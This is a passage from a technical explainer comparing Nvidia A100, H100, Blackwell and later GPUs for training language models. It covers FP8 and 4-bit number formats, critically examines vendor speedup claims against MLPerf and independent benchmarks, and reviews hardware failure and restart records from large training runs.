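If a computation does too little arithmetic per byte of data, the chip is idle part of the time while data is loaded. The H100 needs nearly twice as much arithmetic per byte as the A100 to avoid this.

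The large matrix multiplications in a transformer easily meet this requirement. In the earlier example of GPT-3 on 1,024 A100s, each GPU multiplies a 2,048-token passage by an eighth of the first feedforward matrix. This takes 309 billion operations and moves about 227 MB, or 1,365 FLOP per byte. At peak rates, the multiplication takes 0.99 milliseconds on the A100 and 0.31 on the H100, so it gets the full 3.2-fold speedup.

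The residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, performs only one operation for every 6 bytes moved, because each addition reads two 2-byte numbers and writes one. For the same passage, moving the data takes 74 microseconds on the A100 and 45 on the H100. The H100's faster arithmetic makes no difference here, so this step runs only 1.6 times as fast as on the A100.

Other operations that do little arithmetic per number have the same problem. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022) lists normalization, nonlinear functions and the optimizer's updates as typically limited by memory bandwidth. Software can avoid some of the delay by performing these operations as part of the preceding matrix multiplication, before the numbers return to memory. The optimizer's updates add less delay because they run only once per step. In the GPT-3 example,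 an A100 takes 21 milliseconds of a 31-second step to read all 44 GB of the model data it holds for training.

Even a modest share of such operations limits the overall gain. Suppose they take 20 percent of a training step on the A100, and matrix multiplication takes the rest. At the peak ratios, the same step on the H100 takes

0.8/3.17 + 0.2/1.64 = 0.37

of the original time, so training is 2.7 times as fast. Running the matrix multiplications in FP8 raises this to 4.0, well below 6.3. About half of the remaining time then goes to operations that FP8 hasn't sped up. The 20 percent is an assumption, and the real share depends on the model and the software.

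Text generation also gains less than training from the move to the H100. To produce one token for one user, the GPU reads every parameter and performs two operations on each. A BF16 parameter takes up two bytes, so this is 1 FLOP per byte read. Generating for 100 users at once raises the ratio to about 100, which is still too low to keep either chip's arithmetic units fully busy. Memory bandwidth limits the generation stage of reinforcement learning in the same way.

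NVLink improved less than memory bandwidth. In the GPT-3 example, the 406 GB that each GPU sends within its server takes about 1.35 seconds per step on A100s and 0.9 seconds on H100s. If everything else in the step ran 3.2 times as fast, this traffic would go from taking about 4 percent of the step's time to 9 percent. Nvidia reduced the problem by building switches that can add numbers passing through them. It expected all-reduces inside a server to run up to three times as fast as on the A100.

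### How the Transformer Engine works

A floating-point number has a sign bit, some exponent bits that set its size and some mantissa bits that set its precision. BF16 has 8 exponent bits and 7 mantissa bits. FP8 has only 7 bits for both, and the H100 supports two ways of dividing them:

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Smallest value above zero | Usual role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
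| E4M3 | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.00195 | Parameters and activations |
| E5M2 | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 0.000015 | Gradients |

E4M3 is more precise than E5M2, but the gaps between its values are still wide, with 256 followed by 288 and 320. E5M2 has half as many values between consecutive powers of two but covers a much wider range. Gradients need that range more than precision, according to Nvidia's *Using FP8 and FP4 with Transformer Engine*.

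Suppose a layer's activations include the values 0.0004, 0.0009, 0.012 and 0.05. If the software converts them directly to E4M3, the two smallest round to zero. To prevent this, it can first multiply all the values by a scaling factor of 448 / 0.05 = 8,960, which raises the largest to 448.

| Original | E4M3 without scaling | After multiplying by 8,960 | Rounded to E4M3 | After dividing by 8,960 |
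|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 0 | 3.584 | 3.5 | 0.00039 |
| 0.0009 | 0 | 8.064 | 8 | 0.00089 |
| 0.012 | 0.0117 | 107.52 | 104 | 0.0116 |
| 0.05 | 0.0508 | 448 | 448 | 0.05 |

Scaling rescues the small values but doesn't add precision, so 0.012 still comes back as 0.0116.

Without scaling, values above 448 become 448. In a tensor (a block of numbers, such as one layer's activations) with the values 2, 30, 600 and 1,200, this would make the last two identical. Multiplying the tensor by 448 / 1,200 ≈ 0.37 brings all four values within the limit. But the same factor would turn the 0.0009 in the first tensor into zero, and the first tensor's factor of 8,960 would push every value in this one past the limit.

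During training, errors like these add up. A gradient that rounds to zero contributes nothing to the update, and when large values all become 448, the differences between them are lost. For FP16, an older 16-bit format, developers usually multiply the loss by one factor, which scales all the gradients together. FP8's range is too narrow for a single factor, so developers scale each tensor by its own.

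Micikevicius and colleagues tested this by converting a 1.3-billion-parameter language model from BF16 to E4M3. They measured perplexity, a score of prediction error (lower is better). When they converted only the inputs to matrix multiplications to FP8, several settings shared by all tensors matched the original perplexity of 10.19. When they also converted the residual connections, no shared setting was good enough, and one gave a perplexity of 12.59.

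Finding the current maximum of a tensor means reading the whole tensor once before reading it again to convert it. Nvidia's *FP8 Current Scaling* describes the second read as a significant cost, because memory bandwidth limits the conversion. The Transformer Engine can avoid it with delayed scaling, which uses maximums from earlier steps. Nvidia's *FP8 Delayed Scaling* gives the procedure, and together with the multiplication itself it works like this:

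1. For each tensor, the software looks up the largest absolute value in recent steps, 1,024 of them by default. It divides the FP8 maximum by that value to get the scaling factor.
2. It multiplies the tensor by the factor and rounds each number to FP8. Anything beyond the maximum becomes the maximum.
3. The tensor cores multiply the FP8 matrices and add up the products in a more precise format.
4. The result still includes the scaling factors of both matrices, so the software divides them out.
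5. It records the tensor's actual maximum for later steps. GPUs working on the same tensor share their maximums so that they all use the same factor.

Delayed scaling fails briefly when values rise suddenly. If the first tensor's largest value rose from 0.05 to 0.2, the old factor would scale it to 1,792. The software would cap this at 448, which converts back to 0.05 instead of 0.2. The next step would use a smaller factor.

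Much of the model stays in higher precision. Lacey (2023), in *Accelerating Transformers with FP8*, lists the linear layers as safe for FP8 but recommends 16 or 32 bits for softmax, normalization, most nonlinear functions, residual connections and the loss. (Softmax turns attention scores into weights that add up to one.)

When Nvidia launched the H100, it said that the chip's Transformer Engine chooses between FP8 and 16-bit arithmetic for each layer, based on statistics about the layer's output. But in the published software, the developer marks which parts of the model may use FP8 and picks a scaling method. Within those parts, the software converts inputs to FP8 for every operation it treats as safe, and uses the statistics to set the scaling factors.

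Micikevicius and colleagues trained language models of up to 175 billion parameters with FP8 values and found almost no loss of quality. Three-quarters of the way through training, the largest model had a perplexity of 6.68, compared with 6.65 for BF16. The researchers simulated FP8 by rounding the inputs and doing the arithmetic in 16 bits, so the experiment could measure accuracy but not speed. DeepSeek later used FP8 to train DeepSeek-V3 at full scale.

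### FP8 outside transformers

Nvidia markets the Transformer Engine as designed specifically for transformers. That description fits parts of the software library, which includes ready-made transformer layers, but the circuits can multiply matrices from any kind of model.

Micikevicius and colleagues also trained image-recognition networks that use convolutions instead of attention. ResNet-50, a standard network, scored 76.76 percent with FP8 and 76.71 percent with 16-bit training. Of the 13 image models they tested, only MobileNet v2 lost more accuracy than normal variation between runs would explain. An older translation model built on recurrent layers also trained successfully. Lacey lists both convolutions and a transformer's linear layers as safe for FP8.

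Other chipmakers also support delayed scaling. Intel offers it for its Gaudi accelerators, and AMD's *FP8 training for Flux models* recommends it for image generators on AMD GPUs. Engineers from Arm and Intel also helped write the FP8 proposal.

Transformers benefit so much from FP8 because they consist mostly of large matrix multiplications. Any model that spent most of its time on small operations, even a transformer, would gain little.

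### Nvidia's claim of ninefold faster training

Nvidia claimed that the H100 could train large models up to nine times as fast as the A100. Nvidia's *H100 Transformer Engine Supercharges AI Training, Delivering Up to 6x Higher Performance* gives the example of a mixture-of-experts model with 395 billion parameters, whose training time falls from seven days to 20 hours. Those rounded times imply a speedup of 8.4 times.

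The chip can't account for all of this. Even with FP8, its peak arithmetic rate is 6.3 times the A100's, and its memory and links improved by less. A chart in a later datasheet from Nvidia divides the gain in two:

| Cluster | Speed |
|---|---|
| A100s, 200-gigabit InfiniBand | 1 |
| H100s, 400-gigabit InfiniBand | 5 |
| H100s, NVLink Switch System | 9 |

The NVLink Switch System extends NVLink beyond a single server to up to 256 GPUs. It made training 1.8 times as fast as on H100s with InfiniBand. The fivefold gain also comes partly from the network, because the H100 cluster's InfiniBand was twice as fast as the A100 cluster's.

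The test favored a better network because it placed one expert on each of about 8,000 GPUs, so expert parallelism sent nearly every token across the network. Nvidia expected the new switches to provide nine times the bandwidth of the A100's InfiniBand between the two halves of a 256-GPU cluster. Exchanges among all the GPUs depend heavily on that bandwidth.

Nvidia explains the same number differently on different pages. In its blog post about the Transformer Engine, it mentions NVLink and then credits a combination of computing power and fast memory. In *Magnum IO*, a page about networking software, it credits NVLink, NVLink switches, the software libraries and scaling across servers.

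The speeds were also projections, and the datasheet from September 2024 still labels them that way. The NVLink Switch System wasn't yet available with the H100 when Nvidia announced the chip in 2022. Microsoft's H100 servers connected to one another over InfiniBand, so the fivefold figure was the relevant one for its customers, and only for this kind of model.

For GPT-3, the same datasheet projects a fourfold gain, and Nvidia's product page now leads with that figure. Lacey, presenting for Nvidia in May 2023, put the gain for large language models at up to threefold, with FP8 on the H100 and 16-bit training on the A100. Independent rules of thumb based on the hardware would also suggest roughly threefold, and the gain can be checked directly against benchmark results.

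### Blackwell and 4-bit training

Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, increased both arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. According to *GPU network constants*, an engineer's reference page, a B200 does 2.25 quadrillion dense BF16 operations per second and reads 7.7 TB per second from memory. Both figures are about 2.3 times the H100's, so the ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth hardly changed, at 292 FLOP per byte. The later B300 has 288 GB of memory, more than three times the H100's.

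The GB200 NVL72 rack links 72 GPUs over NVLink, making a network like the one used for the ninefold claim a standard product. Nvidia advertises that the rack trains models four times as fast as the H100. Like the earlier test, this one used a mixture-of-experts model, with 1.8 trillion parameters and about 32,800 GPUs in each cluster. The H100s had NVLink only within groups of eight, so the fourfold figure also combines a faster chip with a better network.

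Blackwell also added finer scaling. In MXFP8, every 32 consecutive values share a scaling factor, so an unusually large value affects only its own block. This lets E4M3 handle gradients as well. NVFP4 uses 4 bits per value, which allows only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Each block of 16 values has its own 8-bit scaling factor, and the whole tensor has another. Including the block factors, NVFP4 uses an average of 4.5 bits per value.

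Nvidia rates 4-bit arithmetic at four times the BF16 speed on the GB200 and six times on the GB300. Its report *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a 12-billion-parameter model trained using 4-bit arithmetic on 10 trillion tokens, with more than twice GPT-3's training compute. The model scored 62.58 percent on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.62 percent for a version trained in 8-bit FP8. On coding tests, it averaged 56.7 percent and the FP8 version averaged 59.5 percent, though Nvidia's researchers suspected that this gap was partly noise.

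Training became unstable when every linear layer used 4 bits. Nvidia kept about 16 percent of the linear layers in BF16, along with attention's internal calculations and several other parts. The software rounds each gradient value up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely, to keep rounding from consistently pushing gradients in one direction.

*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that reduced the loss of quality but still needed some layers in higher precision. An 8-billion-parameter model failed after more than 300 billion tokens with all layers in 4 bits, but with the last 15 percent of layers in BF16 it completed a trillion tokens with a loss less than 1.2 percent higher than BF16 training. The ranking of methods kept changing until well past 150 billion tokens, so a short test can give the wrong ranking.

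Blackwell's successor, Vera Rubin, keeps the 72-GPU rack. Amazon also designs its own training chip, Trainium, which, like Google's TPU, gets most of its speed from units that multiply matrices. Peak rates are comparable between companies only if they are all dense rates for the same number format. Even then, they leave out differences in the network, such as the direct links between neighboring TPUs.

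### From peak rates to training speed

Specifications are most useful as upper limits on performance. The best A100 run in Narayanan and colleagues' tests reached 52 percent of the specified peak, even counting repeated work. How close a particular model gets depends on its matrix sizes, the software and the rest of the cluster, so it can't be determined from a datasheet. Datasheets also omit failure rates and rental prices.

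New number formats make the gap between a chip's peak and achieved speed harder to judge. Nvidia's figure of 1,648 trillion FLOP/s per GB300 with DeepSeek-V3 is roughly 70 percent of the chip's BF16 peak, 35 percent of its FP8 peak or 12 percent of its 4-bit peak. Judging the run's efficiency requires knowing how much of the work used each format.

Converting numbers to a lower-precision format also takes time. Nvidia's *How to Optimize Transformer-Based Models for Low-Precision Training* reports measurements on the B300 with matrix sizes from a 15-billion-parameter protein model. Matrix multiplication in NVFP4 was 4.01 times as fast as in BF16 when the inputs were already in 4 bits, and 2.69 times as fast when the conversion was included. Smaller matrices gained less. For some operations, the software can fall back to FP8 or BF16 without a warning.

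A full training step also includes work that 4-bit arithmetic doesn't speed up. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports that switching from BF16 to NVFP4 made training a 4-billion-parameter model only about 20 percent faster. The developers used NVFP4 for the first 4.5 trillion tokens and then switched to BF16.

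## Benchmark comparisons of the two chips

In tests on GPT-style models, H100s using FP8 trained about three times as fast as A100s using BF16, although the H100's peak rate in those formats is 6.3 times the A100's. With both chips using BF16, the H100s were about 2.2 times as fast. Nvidia advertises a fourfold speedup for GPT-3.

### Tests on a single server

MosaicML's *Benchmarking Large Language Models on NVIDIA H100 GPUs with CoreWeave (Part 1)* describes a 2023 test on one rented server with eight H100s. MosaicML, which sold a model-training platform, measured how fast the server processed training text for GPT models of several sizes. It chose the settings that gave the highest speed and compared the results with those from 80 GB A100s running in BF16.

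With both chips in BF16, the H100 was 2.2 times as fast as the A100. Switching the H100 to FP8 raised the speedup to 3 times for a 7-billion-parameter model and to 3.3 times at best. Larger models gained more from FP8 because they have larger matrices. For large matrix multiplications alone, the H100 in FP8 was about five times as fast as the A100, so the rest of the model limited the overall speedup.

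If memory bandwidth alone explained why the BF16 speedup was 2.2 times instead of 3.2, 47 percent of each training step on the A100 would have to go to bandwidth-limited operations. That seems high for models whose computation is mostly large matrix multiplications. Early H100 software probably accounts for some of the gap.

The largest model in MosaicML's test, with 30 billion parameters, didn't fit in memory, so the company ran it with only four layers. MosaicML also used a single server, partly because Nvidia's Transformer Engine library didn't yet work with PyTorch's tool for sharding a model across GPUs. The results therefore don't cover the performance of the network between servers.

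Lambda, a cloud provider, measured the effect of FP8 separately from that of better software. Nvidia's Transformer Engine library includes faster versions of transformer layers, which also work in BF16 and on the A100. In Lambda's *Unleashing the power of Transformers with NVIDIA Transformer Engine*, a 5-billion-parameter model on eight H100s trained 22 percent faster with the library in BF16 and 61 percent faster with the library in FP8. FP8 itself therefore increased training speed by about 32 percent (1.61 / 1.22), partly because it left enough memory for microbatches four times as large.

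Using the library on both chips, Lambda found that the H100 in FP8 was about 3 times as fast as the A100 in BF16. Dividing by 1.32 to remove the speedup from FP8 makes the H100 about 2.3 times as fast, close to MosaicML's measurement.

| | Both chips in BF16 | H100 in FP8, A100 in BF16 |
|---|---|---|
| MosaicML, several sizes | 2.2 | up to 3.3 |
| Lambda, 5 billion parameters | 2.3 (calculated) | about 3 |

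Both companies had a commercial interest in the H100. MosaicML ran its test with CoreWeave and used the result to argue that the new chip was cheaper per unit of training despite its higher hourly price. But both found much smaller gains than the largest ones Nvidia claimed.

### How MLPerf Training works

MosaicML and Lambda measured how much text the chips processed per second. A chip could do well on that measure even if rounding errors made the model learn less from each token. MLPerf Training, a set of tests from the industry consortium MLCommons, avoids this problem by measuring how long it takes to train a specified model on a specified dataset to a target quality.

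Companies run each test several times, and the score is the average after dropping the fastest and slowest runs. Language results still vary by roughly 5 percent in either direction, according to MLCommons' *MLPerf Training*, so small differences between systems mean little. In the closed division, which most comparisons use, everyone must train the same model. Companies can also submit previews of hardware that isn't on sale yet, as Nvidia did with its first H100 results in November 2022.

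MLPerf scores whole systems, which range from one server to more than 10,000 GPUs. Speeds per GPU are other people's calculations from those scores.

### The GPT-3 test

In June 2023, MLCommons added a test based on GPT-3 that uses the full 175-billion-parameter model. The test starts from a saved model that has already processed 12.5 billion tokens and ends when perplexity on separate text falls to about 14.7. Kanter (2023), in *MLPerf*, puts this training at about 1.3 billion tokens, or 0.4 percent of GPT-3's total. Kanter, the head of MLCommons, wanted a reasonable running time so that more companies could take part. Designing the test still took more than 600,000 accelerator-hours.

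Nvidia ran it on its own cluster and, together with CoreWeave, on 3,584 of CoreWeave's H100s, which finished in 10.9 minutes. It later used larger clusters:

| Date | H100s | Minutes | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 512 | 64.3 | 549 |
| June 2023 | 768 | 44.8 | 573 |
| June 2023 | 3,584 | 10.9 | 651 |
| November 2023 | 10,752 | 3.9 | 699 |
| 2024 | 11,616 | 3.4 | 658 |

The 3,584-GPU run finished in about a sixth of the time of the 512-GPU run but used 19 percent more GPU-hours. CoreWeave's 3,584-GPU run used 4.7 times as many GPUs as its 768-GPU run and was about 4.2 times as fast, a scaling efficiency of 89 percent by Nvidia's calculation.

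Training on rented GPUs was not noticeably slower. On 768 GPUs, CoreWeave's cluster was nearly as fast as Nvidia's own. Nvidia's *Acing the Test* reports that Microsoft Azure and Nvidia each entered 10,752 H100s later that year and finished within 2 percent of each other.

At the pace of the 10.9-minute run, training GPT-3 on all 300 billion tokens would take about 42 hours on 3,584 H100s, if nothing broke. The 10.9 minutes is sometimes mistaken for the full training time. Nvidia estimated eight days for a full training run on its 10,752 GPUs. At the pace of its benchmark result, OpenAI's 300 billion tokens would take about 15 hours, and eight days would cover nearly 4 trillion, so Nvidia must have assumed far more text than OpenAI used.

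The result also doesn't compare the H100 with the A100, because the only chips in the first GPT-3 round were the H100 and Intel's Gaudi2, according to AIwire's *MLPerf Training 3.0 Showcases LLM; Nvidia Dominates, Intel/Habana Also Impress* (2023). Intel acknowledged that the H100 was about 3.6 times as fast as the Gaudi2, but this again combines a difference in chips with a difference in number format. Intel's entry used BF16 because its software didn't support FP8 yet.

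Separately from MLPerf's scores, Nvidia estimated that the 10,752 H100s would be 73 times as fast at training GPT-3 as an earlier system with 512 A100s. The H100 system had 21 times as many GPUs, which works out to about 3.5 times the speed per GPU. GPUs in larger clusters usually run less efficiently, so clusters of equal size might show a somewhat larger gain.

### Which A100 result to compare with

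The answer also depends on the age of the A100 result. In the November 2022 round, Nvidia compared the H100 with two sets of A100 results:

| A100 results used | H100's largest gain |
|---|---|
| First submission, from 2020 | 6.7 times |
| Latest submission, from 2022 | 2.6 times |

The A100 hardware was the same in both cases, but better software had made it up to 2.5 times as fast, according to Nvidia's *Leading MLPerf Training 2.1 with Full Stack Optimizations for AI*. These are the best results from tests on images, speech, recommendations and language, so most tests showed smaller gains. Six months later, improved software had made the H100 up to 17 percent faster, and its largest advantage over the 2022 A100 results had risen to 3.1 times the speed.

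The same thing happens with GPT-3, for which Narayanan and colleagues measured 140 trillion FLOP/s per A100 in 2021, or 105 trillion excluding repeated calculations. The 512 H100s in the 2023 test averaged about 690 trillion each by the 6ND rule, 6.6 times the lower A100 figure. That is about twice the gain in the single-server tests, because the H100s also benefited from two more years of software development.

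Server makers' comparisons need similar care. Dell advertised a gain of over 600 percent on BERT, an older language model with 340 million parameters, but it compared eight H100s with four A100s. Per GPU, the gain was about 3.5 times. Gigabyte's results show how much the model matters:

| Gigabyte's test | Reduction in training time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 72% | 3.6 |
| Image classification | 52% | 2.1 |
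| Speech recognition | 44% | 1.8 |

BERT is the only transformer of the three. Nvidia found that the Transformer Engine with FP8 made BERT training 37 percent faster on the same H100s, similar to Lambda's 32 percent.

Some of the software gains came from reducing delays rather than speeding up the GPUs' arithmetic. In one image test, Nvidia's largest cluster became 2.3 times as fast after engineers improved the CPU code that scored the model. In another, they removed points where the GPUs had to wait for the CPUs. This made a group of 32 H100s 25 to 30 percent faster but hardly helped the A100s, where the waiting had mattered less because the chips were slower.

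Between 2023 and 2024, software improvements also made Nvidia's 512-GPU H100 run on the GPT-3 test 27 percent faster, bringing it to 904 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, or 46 percent of the FP8 peak. By late 2024, the total speedup since the test began was 1.3 times, according to Nvidia's *Peak Training*. Nvidia reports that the newer GB300 chip improved by about as much on DeepSeek-V3 in three months of 2026. So a chip's first results tend to understate what it can do, and using an older chip's first results as the baseline exaggerates the progress between generations.

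### Whether FP8 harms the model

MosaicML trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model twice with the same settings, once in FP8 on H100s and once in BF16 on A100s. Each run covered about 26 billion tokens. The loss fell along nearly the same curve in both runs, and the finished models scored similarly on tests of everyday reasoning such as HellaSwag and PIQA. These results are encouraging for FP8 training, but each run used less than a thousandth of GPT-3's training compute.

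In MLPerf, Nvidia used FP8 for parts of a much larger model, with 175 billion parameters, and still reached the required quality. If FP8 had slowed learning, the extra training would have increased Nvidia's benchmark time. But a run of 1.3 billion tokens is too short to reveal problems that build up slowly, such as the late failure in Agrusa and colleagues' 4-bit training. In September 2023, Kanter still described FP8 as "on the frontier of feasibility" because of concerns about numerical stability.

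The simulated FP8 training by Micikevicius and colleagues and the full-scale training of DeepSeek-V3 are better evidence than the small tests, which agree with both but couldn't have settled the question alone.

### The H100 against newer chips

MLCommons last used the GPT-3 test in late 2024, then replaced it with one based on Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The new test starts from Meta's finished model and trains it further. *About MLPerf Training* explains that MLCommons first tried a model trained on only 32 billion tokens, but the results varied too much from run to run.

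In June 2025, 512 GPUs of the H100's generation, Hopper, took 269 minutes on this test. The same number of Blackwell GPUs took 121 minutes, or 2.2 times as fast by Nvidia's comparison. In November 2025, 2,560 Blackwell GPUs using 4-bit arithmetic and better software took 18.8 minutes, 3 times as fast as the same number of Hopper GPUs. Nvidia calculates that each Blackwell GPU had become 42 percent faster since June, so the increase from 2.2 to 3 times came mostly from the number format and software rather than the chip.

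These were the first MLPerf training results to use 4-bit arithmetic, though Nvidia switched to FP8 for the last few steps to improve accuracy. The results therefore show that a mixture of formats can reach the target, but leave open whether 4-bit arithmetic alone can.

The GB300, a faster version of Blackwell, was more than 4 times as fast as Hopper on the Llama test, according to Nvidia. The gap with the H100 may be slightly larger, because Hopper also includes the H200, a later chip with more memory. In an earlier test, the H200 was 14 percent faster than the H100.

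Vera Rubin entered MLPerf in November 2026 and was 1.4 to 2 times as fast per GPU as the GB300, depending on the model. Nvidia reports that 1,024 Vera Rubin GPUs completed the DeepSeek-V3 benchmark in 4.14 minutes, while the same number of GB300s took 8.03 minutes. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports a scaling efficiency of about 97 percent between 256 and 1,024 GPUs.

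Nvidia compared Vera Rubin only with the GB300, but its speed relative to Hopper can be estimated from one test, which fine-tunes the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 2 by adding small matrices and training only those. On this test, the GB300 was nearly 5 times as fast as Hopper and Vera Rubin was 1.5 times as fast as the GB300, which implies that Vera Rubin was about 7 times as fast as Hopper. This is only a rough guide to full training, which updates every parameter.

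### Who takes part, and how long the runs last

Nearly all the entries come from companies that sell or rent the hardware. MLCommons (2026) lists 24 participants in the June 2026 round, including Nvidia, AMD, Google, server makers and cloud providers. Participants review each other's results, and every entry must reach the same quality target, so the published times are more trustworthy than ordinary advertising. But companies choose which tests to enter and can leave out a chip that would do badly.

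AIwire concluded in 2023 that the training tests mostly tracked Nvidia's own progress. Competition has since increased. Google (2026) published ten results in November from its TPUs and Nvidia GPUs. Even so, by Nvidia's count, about 80 percent of the closed-division entries in that round ran on Nvidia hardware.

Companies also tune their software for each test. For the GPT-3 test, Nvidia adjusted how the H100 divided its power. Nvidia publishes the code, so customers can use the same improvements, but a developer with a different model may have to repeat much of the work.

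MLPerf results are very weak evidence of reliability. At the failure rate Meta saw with Llama 3.1, a cluster of 3,584 GPUs would have an unexpected interruption about every 14 hours, or about 50 times in a month of training. Only about one in 80 benchmark runs of 10.9 minutes would be interrupted, and dropping the slowest run could remove it from the score.

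## Records of large training runs

The best evidence on failures in large training runs comes from developers' published accounts of real runs. Meta needed about 100 restarts in two months to train OPT-175B on 992 A100s. When it later trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, the job stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days.

### OPT-175B on A100s

OPT-175B has the same number of parameters as GPT-3. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT* that training reached speeds of up to 147 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, or 47 percent of the A100's peak. They planned to train the model on 300 billion tokens, as many as GPT-3. The run lasted about two months, but at top speed 300 billion tokens would take 25 days by the 6ND rule, or 33 days if the 147 trillion includes recomputed activations.

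Hardware failures forced Meta's team to restart training manually at least 35 times. Each time, the team paused training, ran tests to find faulty servers, removed them and resumed from the last saved copy of the model. It removed more than 100 servers, which suggests another 70 or more automatic restarts. Meta also released the team's logbook. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) counts over 40 interruptions in two weeks of the logbook, some of them not caused by hardware.

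Numerical problems also delayed training. Sometimes the loss began to rise instead of falling, and the team had to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model and lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. OPT used FP16, and these problems tended to occur when the loss scaling factor collapsed to zero.

### Llama 3 on H100s

Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, about 120 times as much as GPT-3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of 43 percent on 8,192 H100s and 41 percent on 16,384. Meta kept the total batch size the same when it doubled the number of GPUs, so each copy of the model had less work per step. In the last stage, which used very long passages, MFU was 38 percent.

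Some A100-era runs used a larger share of their chips' peak speed than Llama 3 did. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites 55.2 percent for a 175-billion-parameter model that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, trained on 12,288 GPUs of the A100's generation. That is about 172 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, compared with 400 trillion for Llama 3, which is 2.3 times as fast. MosaicML and Lambda found nearly the same ratio on single servers in BF16. The models and software differed, so the close match is partly luck. But the H100's arithmetic improved more than its memory and links, so one would expect it to reach a lower share of its much higher peak.

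During the 54 days that Meta describes, the job stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of those stops, for work such as firmware upgrades. The other 419 had these causes:

| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 35% |
| GPU main memory | 72 | 17% |
| Other GPU faults | 48 | 11% |
| Software bugs | 54 | 13% |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | 8% |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 | 8% |
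| Everything else | 30 | 7% |

"The Llama 3 Herd of Models", Meta's paper, lists faulty GPUs as the cause of 30.1 percent of unexpected training interruptions, and later papers repeat the figure. But the paper counts 148 such interruptions out of 419, which is 35 percent. GPU problems of all kinds caused 64 percent, not the printed 58.7 percent.

Even so, the cluster spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training. It lost at most 5.4 of the 54 days, or an average of about 17 minutes per interruption. Only three interruptions needed significant manual work, and software handled the rest.

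The run also slowed by 1 to 2 percent in the middle of the day, when higher temperatures made the GPUs lower their clock speeds. When tens of thousands of GPUs paused or resumed together, the data center's power use changed by tens of megawatts. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes a cluster where training raised the server room's temperature by about 5°C, possibly causing memory and NVLink errors. Failures became much less frequent after the operators improved the cooling.

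### Failure rates and cluster size

Llama 3's 419 interruptions in 1,296 hours work out to one every 3.1 hours. If each GPU failed at the same rate in a cluster of 100,000, the interval would be

3.1 hours × 16,384 / 100,000 = 0.51 hours

or about 30 minutes. The rate per GPU varies a lot between clusters, however. The last column below multiplies the number of GPUs by the time between interruptions.

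| Training job | GPUs | Time between interruptions | GPU-years per interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 992 A100s | 14 hours | 1.6 |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 H100s | 3.1 hours | 5.8 |
| A later Meta job | about 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 9.5 |
| Solar Open | 480 B200s | 56 hours | 3.1 |

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) is the source for the third row and reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. The table assumes eight GPUs per server. After Meta fixed some of the faults behind earlier GPU failures and removed malfunctioning GPUs more aggressively, "faulty GPU" fell from the top cause of interruptions to fourth, with 7 percent of the total.

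At that job's rate, 100,000 GPUs would run for about 50 minutes between interruptions. *TrainMover* (2024) cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for other Meta jobs with 1,024 GPUs, which would mean a failure every five minutes on 100,000. The 30-minute figure is a reasonable middle estimate, but failure rates can differ tenfold between a well-run cluster and a bad one.

Definitions of failure also differ. The OPT figure covers only hardware failures, while the others include software. ByteDance's monitoring system detected 38,236 explicit failures in three months on 9,600 GPUs, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, and the cluster still spent 97 percent of its time on useful training. That is one failure every three and a half minutes, so most of the failures can't have stopped a whole run.

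### Checkpoints, spare nodes and restarts

One fault can stop thousands of healthy GPUs because they all contribute to the same sums. If one GPU never sends its part, the others in its group wait, and then the groups that need their results wait too. Deng, Zhang and colleagues found in *Mycroft* (2025) that a fault can spread through a whole cluster this way within a few hundred milliseconds.

The faulty GPU is hard to find because every GPU seems to be stuck at once. In one case at ByteDance, a GPU broke without producing an error message, and the job sat idle for 10 minutes until the communication software timed out. Engineers could reproduce the fault only by training a small model on the suspect machines for more than six hours. ByteDance's tool now records each GPU's progress on its transfers. It detects a problem within 15 seconds in 90 percent of cases and identifies the faulty GPU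 within 20 seconds in 60 percent.

Developers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters and the optimizer's data, to avoid starting over. When a server fails, the software replaces it, loads the last checkpoint on every GPU and repeats the steps since then. Developers usually keep a few spare servers ready. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training a 65-billion-parameter model on 60 servers, with four in reserve, and reports hardware problems almost every week.

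Checkpoints don't help much against silent data corruption, in which a chip gives wrong answers without crashing, because the software may save the damaged model before anyone notices. Such corruption caused only six of Llama 3's interruptions. In Meta's later job, numerical errors of this general kind caused 37 interruptions, all from seven servers, and some took days to trace. In one case, the values of 32 out of 2 trillion parameters had suddenly jumped above 10 million.

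Customers who rent GPUs can have trouble avoiding faulty servers. Falcon-180B's developers trained on 4,096 A100s in a cloud that gave them a new, anonymous set of servers after every restart. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) reports that they couldn't keep a list of suspect machines, so they tested each new set with large matrix multiplications before training. Nvidia trained Nemotron-H on 6,144 H100s using a cloud service that traced each failure to a server and kept that server out of the next attempt. *Nemotron-H* (2025) reports that the average time between failures became 3.3 times as long.

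### A cluster of 504 B200s

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) is the most detailed public record of restarts. It covers the South Korean cluster on which the company Upstage trained Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model, in late 2025. The cluster had 60 servers for training and three spares. Lablup supplied the scheduling software, and SK Telecom ran the cloud.

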